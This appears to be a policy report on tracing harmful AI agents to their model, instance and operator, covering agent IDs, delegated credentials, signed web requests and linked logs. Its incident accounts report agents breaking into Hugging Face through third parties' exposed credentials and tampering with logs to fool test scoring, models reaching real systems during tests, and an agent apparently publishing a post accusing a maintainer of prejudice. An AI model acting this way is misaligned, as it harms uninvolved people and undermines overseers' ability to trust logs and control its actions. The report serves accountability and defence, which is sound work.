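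Greenblatt was one of three investigators from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises, according to the report's introduction, which beSpacific (2026) reprinted. Having outside investigators was better than relying on OpenAI's account alone, but OpenAI still controlled the evidence and could redact the report. The investigators say the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise.

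According to Greenblatt's summary, the agents also tried to tamper with logs as part of an effort to fool the scoring of their test. An operator's log is weaker evidence if its agents can change it, so it helped that Hugging Face had kept its own log.

The agents reached their target through other companies' systems. Akshat Bubna, chief technology officer of the cloud company Modal, told Reuters that a Modal customer had left a service open to anyone on the internet and that the agent had used it. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, quotes the statement. According to OpenAI's report, the agents also used third parties' publicly exposed credentials. An investigator working backwards from Hugging Face's log could easily have reached one of these innocent parties first and suspected it of the attack.

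### The post about a matplotlib maintainer

In the third case, the operator was a private person. In February 2026, Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the Python charting library matplotlib, rejected code from an account on the code-sharing site GitHub. He cited a rule that contributions must come from people, according to a news summary in the AI Incident Database. A reply from the account linked to a blog post that accused him of prejudice.

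That week, outsiders could see an account name, the rejected code, the post and a row of crustacean emoji that suggested OpenClaw, a program for running agents on one's own computer (Willison, 2026). None of this identified the model or the operator. The Decoder's *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents* reported that the agent, which called itself MJ Rathbun, was still active on GitHub and that nobody had claimed responsibility.

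The operator came forward in mid-February but didn't give his name. The Decoder reports that he called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to open-source software without human help. He said he had not ordered the post or read it before it appeared, and he apologised to Shambaugh.

An outsider can't easily check this declaration. A person can show that he controls an account by posting from it, but that doesn't show whether he ordered an earlier post. The agent's instructions and chat history might show that, but the operator has them and could edit them before sharing them. GitHub presumably has an email address and some network addresses for the account. If the agent used a commercial model, the company running it may also have the requests. Shambaugh would have needed help from both companies to test the operator's story.

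An agent may not have written the post. 404 Media calls MJ Rathbun an "alleged" AI agent and says that much of the activity on Moltbook, a social network for agents, came from people posing as AI. A person who wants to insult a stranger has an obvious reason to blame a machine. If a person wrote the post, people would be accepting human work as AI output, which is the reverse of provenance laundering, and all four questions would be the wrong ones to ask.

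### Counting the intermediaries

| | Philadelphia tip | Hugging Face break-in | Matplotlib post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Anthropic | OpenAI | A person who didn't give his name |
| Model's developer | Anthropic | OpenAI | Not visible from outside |
| Known parties between agent and target | None | At least one, the Modal customer | GitHub, which hosted the account |
| What the victim found without help | Nothing | That an AI agent did it | An account name and the probable software |
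| Time until the operator came forward | 81 days after the tip | Eight days after containment | Days |
| Who supplied the missing link | Anthropic | OpenAI | The operator |

The case with the fewest intermediaries took the longest to trace. A simple explanation is that a single polite message to a tip line doesn't set off alarms the way an attack with thousands of actions does. Three cases are too few to show a pattern.

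Intermediaries matter more to what a victim can discover alone. In all three cases the operator came forward, and no published account describes a victim tracing an agent to its operator without such help. These cases make agents look easier to trace than they are, because an incident whose operator stayed silent would be missing from the table or have blank entries.

### Adding a reseller and an outside operator

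In the first two incidents, the developer ran its own agents. Suppose instead that a marketing firm's agent, using Claude through a shadow API, had sent the Philadelphia tip by mistake. The tip's text would probably still have passed through Anthropic's servers. But Anthropic found the real tip among its own tests, and it would have had much less reason and perhaps no right to search a customer's traffic for invented witnesses. If the police had asked about the tip, Anthropic could have named only the account that the reseller used. The trace would probably have ended there, because the people behind most of the shadow APIs described earlier have no verifiable identity.

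A company can miss incidents even when it searches its own logs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of about 141,000 transcripts that found three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests. The scan missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth case, from January, which Anthropic found in August while collecting transcripts to share with METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million (about 2%), which Claude reviewed. The search found the same four cases and no others as serious.

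All four incidents happened in tests built by one outside partner. Claude was told in these tests that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given it access. So even when the developer, model and instance are known, deciding who could have prevented the harm may require finding out who set up the test.

Some of the logs an investigator needs may not exist. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a setting that disabled both safety filters and logging on Anthropic's human-feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms, and outside vendors, not Anthropic, had vetted them. Anthropic could still estimate how many exchanges took place, so it had some record of the traffic. But logging was disabled where an intermediary stood between the company and the people using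 its model, which is where an investigator would most need it.

For Hugging Face, the biggest change would have been the use of a publicly sold model. Only OpenAI could run the research model that did most of the damage, so identifying that model would also have identified the operator. A publicly sold model may have millions of users, so an investigator might need records from Modal's customer, the company hosting the agent, the reseller and OpenAI. At the 80% success rate assumed earlier for each company, the whole trace would succeed only about 41% of the time (0.8⁴). OpenAI would also have been less likely to notice anything, because the agents would have been running on somebody else's computers. If the operator had used a downloaded model, OpenAI would have had no records of its use.

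An outside operator doesn't always make tracing harder. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5 this year. In nine of its 43 test runs, the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations. AISI published its own report on 4 August, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) followed on 23 October. Because AISI knew which model it had run and was willing to publish what it had observed, nobody had to trace the activity back from a victim's server.

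Even there, it was harder to determine who could have prevented the harm. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, as it normally did at the time, and the test ran without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its generally released models. Either blocking internet access or applying those safeguards might have prevented the harm, so both organisations may be responsible.

Unlike a shadow API, AISI could be found and was willing to answer. The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and to have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the companies' investigations. That would be an improvement for agents that the companies run themselves, but it would do little for somebody in Shambaugh's position, because the only full record of the operator's instructions may be on the operator's own computer.

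## Identifiers, signed requests and logs for AI agents

When a website receives a harmful request from an AI agent, its only evidence of the sender may be a network address and a software name that anybody can fake. Researchers and internet companies are developing ways for agents to attach better evidence to their requests.

Suppose a small property firm hires an agent from a reseller to report broken street lamps near its buildings. The reseller runs the agent's software and browser on its own servers, and buys access to a model from another company. One night the agent uses the city council's website to report a gas leak. There is no leak, but the council closes a street until morning. It then wants to know which model the agent was using, which instance sent the report and which operator the agent was working for.

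### Agent identifiers

Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *IDs for AI Systems*, propose giving an ID to every instance of an AI system, which roughly means every chat session or agent run. The ID contains a unique identifier and a set of attributes, which are facts about the instance or links to them. It would work like this:

1. The company running the system creates an ID when a user starts a new instance.
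2. It signs the ID and ties it to what that instance produces.
3. The agent sends the ID with each request to a website.
4. The website checks the signature and stores the ID.

Chan and colleagues suggest that an AI instance's ID come with a document describing the system, a list of its past incidents, and the IDs of any instances that created it or that it created. They would add the user's identity only where the stakes are high, such as when an agent works with critical infrastructure. *AICID* (2026), a proposal for AI systems credited as authors of scientific papers, always includes it. Each record gives the model's name and version, a creation date and a human operator, who must log in with ORCID, the identifier many researchers use. However, the operator decides whether a new model needs a new AICID, so one identifier may cover the work of several models.

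Links between the IDs of different instances could help with tracing when agents create other agents. In one of Chan and colleagues' scenarios, an agent sets up sub-agents at several AI companies to make scam calls. The police start with the telephone company's record of one call and follow the linked IDs back to the original agent and its user. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the police might be able to do this with network addresses alone, so the IDs might only save time. A user can also break the link by copying text from one session into a new one.

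The signature on an ID stops other people from forging it, but the issuer can still put false information in it. A reseller that issues the ID can name an expensive model in it while running a cheap one.

### Delegated credentials

A delegated credential shows that somebody allowed the agent to act. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) builds such credentials on OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the systems behind many "log in with" buttons. For the property firm, the process could look like this:

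1. An employee logs in to an identity service.
2. The employee approves a limited task, such as reporting street-lamp faults to the council until Friday.
3. The service issues a signed token that names the employee, the agent and those limits.
4. The agent presents the token to the council's website.
5. The website checks the signature, the date and the permitted task before accepting a report.

The website could then have refused the gas report because the token covered only lamps. But if the agent had filed the leak under "street lighting", software that checked only the category would have accepted it.

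The token proves that somebody logged in as the employee and approved those limits, but not that this person wanted the particular report or had the right to act for the firm. Similarly, Blycha and colleagues point out that current agent protocols can show that an agent was technically authorised but not who is legally responsible for it.

OAuth is also poorly suited to agents because, according to *AI Identity* (2026), it assumes that a person is present to consent and that permission passes only once, from one program to one server. If developers use it unchanged, an agent either reuses the person's token, which makes its actions look like that person's, or gets a key with far too much access. If one agent delegates to a second and the second to a third, no production-ready standard lets every website trace the permission back to the original person.

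*OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025) proposes that the receiving system check every step in such a chain, and that no agent pass on more permission than it has. An agent with permission to report lamps in one district could let another agent cover a single street in that district, but not the whole city.

### Signed web requests

Signed web requests are already in use. The main system is called Web Bot Auth, and it applies a 2024 internet standard, HTTP Message Signatures, to automated traffic. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, set out the current draft. They work at Google and at Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for many websites. The process has four steps:

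1. The service that sends the agent's requests creates a private key and publishes the matching public key at a web address.
2. For each request, it signs the name of the website it is contacting, the address of its public key, and the times when the signature was made and will expire.
3. It sends the signature along with the request.
4. The website fetches the public key, checks the signature and records the key's address. It can keep a copy of the key for later requests.

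A valid signature proves that someone with a key published at that address signed those parts of the request. Meunier and Major state that it doesn't show who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorised the request. It doesn't identify the model either, since the reseller could change models and keep the same key.

The signature also doesn't have to cover the text of a submitted form. Meunier and Major make including a hash of the text optional because most automated requests only fetch pages. Without the hash, the council could prove that the reseller's key signed a request to its website, but not that the request mentioned gas. Anyone who obtained a signed request could also resend it with different text until the signature expired.

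The draft recommends an expiry time of no more than 24 hours. Cloudflare suggests about a minute, according to *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026). A website could also detect copies by requiring a one-time number in every request and storing the numbers it has already received. Singh had not seen any website or security service do this (*Hosted Key Directories for Web Bot Auth*, 2026).

### Linked logs

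Each company that handles a request usually gives it a number of its own. Logs are linked if each company also stores the number that the previous or next company used. In the gas-leak case, the logs might contain these numbers:

| Party | Number it received | Number it created |
|---|---|---|
| Property firm | None | Task 118 |
| Reseller | Task 118 | Run 7302 |
| Model company | Run 7302 | Model request 90455 |
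| Council | Run 7302 | Report 5561 |

The council looks up report 5561 and finds run 7302. The reseller matches that run to task 118, which the firm can use to find the employee's instruction. The model company can look up run 7302 to confirm which model answered. If the reseller hadn't stored 118 and 7302 together, nothing would link the firm's records to the council's. The council can store these numbers without learning who the firm is, so linking logs need not reveal every customer's identity to every website.

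*Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) proposes putting the agent's identifier in every log entry, linking the identifier to the model version and settings, and naming a person responsible for the agent. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, want one log entry for every handoff between agents.

A log is useful only if the company still has it. If the firm keeps its log for a year, the reseller for 30 days and the model company for six months, the council has 30 days to complete the trace. Anthropic took 72 days to find its model's false tip to the Philadelphia police, so a log kept for only 30 days would already have been deleted.

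The log also has to be intact. The reseller could change an entry after hearing about the closed street. It could avoid this suspicion by regularly sending a hash of its log to an outside organisation, because any later change would then be detectable. This wouldn't help if the entry was false from the start. If the reseller is in another country, the council may also need a foreign court's help to see the log.

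### Tracing the false gas report

When everyone cooperates, the request can carry two signatures. Meunier and Major give an example in which Alice's agent uses another company's browser. The agent signs the request, and the browser company then adds a signature that also covers the agent's. Similarly, the council could receive one signature made with the property firm's key and one made with the reseller's. The two signatures would show that the reseller forwarded a request signed with the firm's key, but not that the firm authorised the reseller to act for it. The delegated credential could provide that evidence if it also named the reseller.

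Now suppose the reseller replaces the firm's identity with its own. It removes the firm's signature and credential, lists itself as the operator, gives the run a new number and signs the request with its own key.

| Question | Every party cooperates | The reseller substitutes its own identity |
|---|---|---|
| Which model? | The agent's ID names it, and the model company's log confirms it | The ID gives only the reseller's word, unless the model company can find the request |
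| Which instance? | The ID gives the run number, and the reseller's log shows what happened during the run | Only the reseller can match the new number to a run |
| Which operator? | The credential and the firm's signature lead to the firm, whose log shows the task | The council's and the model company's records name the reseller, and only the reseller's own records name the firm |

The signature check still succeeds because the reseller sent the request. An editing program does something similar when it signs a new manifest for a picture that has lost its old one. The reseller may have an ordinary commercial reason, such as keeping its customer list from a model company that might sell to those customers directly.

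The model company might still be able to confirm the model by searching its records for the wording of the false report.

Some services sign agents' requests in a way that hides the operator. Rijo reports that Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore, which companies use to run agents, signs browser traffic with its own key, and that Amazon plans to introduce keys for individual customers. Singh notes that when a platform holds the keys, websites see the platform as the accountable party, even though someone else directs the agent. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* describes a better arrangement, in which the company's URL Scanner runs on another Cloudflare service, Browser Rendering, but has its own signature, so websites can distinguish the two.

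Even the substituted signature helps the council by giving it a company to ask. The reseller would have a reason to keep its records if the law made it either name its customer or pay for the street closure, much as the EU's product liability directive makes distributors liable when they can't name their supplier. This depends on the reseller being a real company, since anyone can publish a key at a new web address and abandon it the next day.

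### Who signs requests so far

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) examined 30 agents and found only one, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, that signed its requests. Six presented themselves as ordinary Chrome browsers on home or local connections. Twenty-one had no documented default for telling people they were dealing with an AI.

More companies have since started signing requests. Rijo reports that Google signs some of its agent's requests but calls this experimental, and advises websites to keep relying mainly on network addresses. Visa and Mastercard have built agent payment systems that use the same signatures. In *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test*, Rijo (2026) reports that Meta began signing some requests from its Muse agent around 12 October without announcing it, but that few of the requests were signed by the end of that month.

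The technical standard is unfinished. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, adopted the Web Bot Auth draft on 1 September 2026. In July, Singh had found that at least one major verification service accepted only an older format for a required part of the request, so an agent that followed the latest draft could fail the check.

A companion draft by Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier (2026), *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth*, would let a service publish a "card" stating its identity, purpose and expected number of requests. The service fills in the card itself, so the stated purpose is no more reliable than a stock contributor's answer about AI.

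These figures show who signs, but not how often a victim has used a signature to identify an operator. In the Philadelphia, Hugging Face and matplotlib incidents, the operators came forward themselves.

### Privacy and pseudonyms

An identifier that stays the same everywhere would let websites track an agent much as they track people with cookies. A personal agent might visit the websites of a clinic, a bank and a political party, and anyone who combined the three logs would learn a lot about its user. Chan and colleagues also warn that a government could force an AI company to reveal who is behind an ID, or that thieves could steal the records linking IDs to people.

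Web Bot Auth avoids part of this problem because its keys are meant to identify services, not people. But if a million people use the same agent service, a website that blocks the service's key because of one abusive user also blocks everyone else. Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) describes the underlying difficulty that websites see the intermediary but not the user. Rijo's *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (2026) reports one response, a "Hashed User ID", which is a code that lets a website act against a single account behind a shared agent. An unnamed coalition is also taking the question of agent identity to the IETF.

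The privacy such a code gives depends on how the service makes it. If the service hashed only the user's email address, anyone with a list of addresses could hash them all and look for matches. Adding a secret to the hash input would prevent this, and also adding the website's name would give each user a different code on every site. Each website could then block an abusive account, but websites couldn't combine their logs by matching codes.

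The service could keep the real name and reveal it only under a court order. This would suit the council, which can refuse further reports from a code without knowing whose it is and go to court if it wants compensation. Like sealed logs for AI pictures, this protects users only where courts are independent. It also works only if somebody checked the name at the start. If the reseller opened the account, the court order would reveal the reseller's name, and the council would need a second order to find the firm.

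### Stolen keys and private models

Someone who steals a signing key can send requests that look exactly like the owner's. Web Bot Auth has no way to revoke a key immediately. The owner can remove the key from the published list, but a website may keep accepting it until the website's stored copy of the list expires. If websites refreshed their copies once a day at times spread evenly around the clock, half would still accept the stolen key twelve hours after its removal. Singh recommends that services hosting keys for many operators set copies to expire within minutes, and he uses five minutes in his own software.

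*AI Identity* describes another protection for credentials, in which a vault stores the real password or key and gives the agent only a reference to it. A thief who copies the reference can't use it. The vault doesn't help if somebody takes control of the agent, since the agent can still send requests to the vault.

An ID system that people trust too much could make ID theft worse for the victim. If the gas report had carried a stolen ID, the council might have blamed an innocent firm that lacked the money or expertise to prove that the system had failed. Chan and colleagues therefore advise investigators not to treat an ID as conclusive. The firm's own log could help if it showed that no agent was running that night.

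People who run downloaded models on their own computers have no company to issue their agents an ID. They can create a key and sign their agent's requests, but others have only their word for which model it uses. Chan and colleagues suggest a service modelled on Let's Encrypt, which automatically gives websites the certificates they need for encrypted connections. This would make signing easy for honest hobbyists, but it would have little effect on people who want to stay hidden, because they can leave their requests unsigned.

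### Refusing agents without identification

Websites can't easily turn away every agent that doesn't identify itself, because people's browsers don't normally sign requests either. Meunier and Major stress that an unsigned request doesn't show whether the sender is a person or a machine, or whether anyone is evading anything. A website that refused all unsigned requests would lock out nearly all its human visitors. Refusing only obvious agents would encourage the rest to imitate ordinary browsers such as Chrome.

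*Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a briefing for public services and businesses, recommends refusing an agent that declares itself but has no signature. Loosemore also acknowledges that an agent working in a customer's own browser may be indistinguishable from the customer. A strict rule would then mainly affect agents that declare themselves.

The burden would also fall on small operators, such as hobbyists or three-person firms, which may have no permanent web address at which to publish a key. Singh proposes hosted directories that would publish public keys for many small operators while each kept its own private key, much as email providers already publish keys for small firms. Each operator would need a separate web address within the directory, or a website might block all of them because one had misbehaved. Operators could appear under pseudonyms after the host had checked who they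 were. The problem is real, though Singh has an interest in this solution, having built software for such a directory.

Services have milder options than refusal. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) proposes that agents identify themselves in each request and that websites limit how many requests an agent can make instead of blocking agents. Chan and colleagues recommend limited experiments and would still let agents without IDs use services. They think the case for requiring IDs is strongest for large payments and for services that contact people.

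Some of the council's best protection doesn't depend on identifying anyone. Loosemore recommends limiting the action itself, with measures such as a spending cap, a second confirmation before anything serious and a way to undo mistakes. For example, the council could send one engineer with a gas detector before closing the street. This would work equally well whether the report came from an agent, a prankster or a mistaken neighbour, but the council still wouldn't know who should pay for the engineer's visit.
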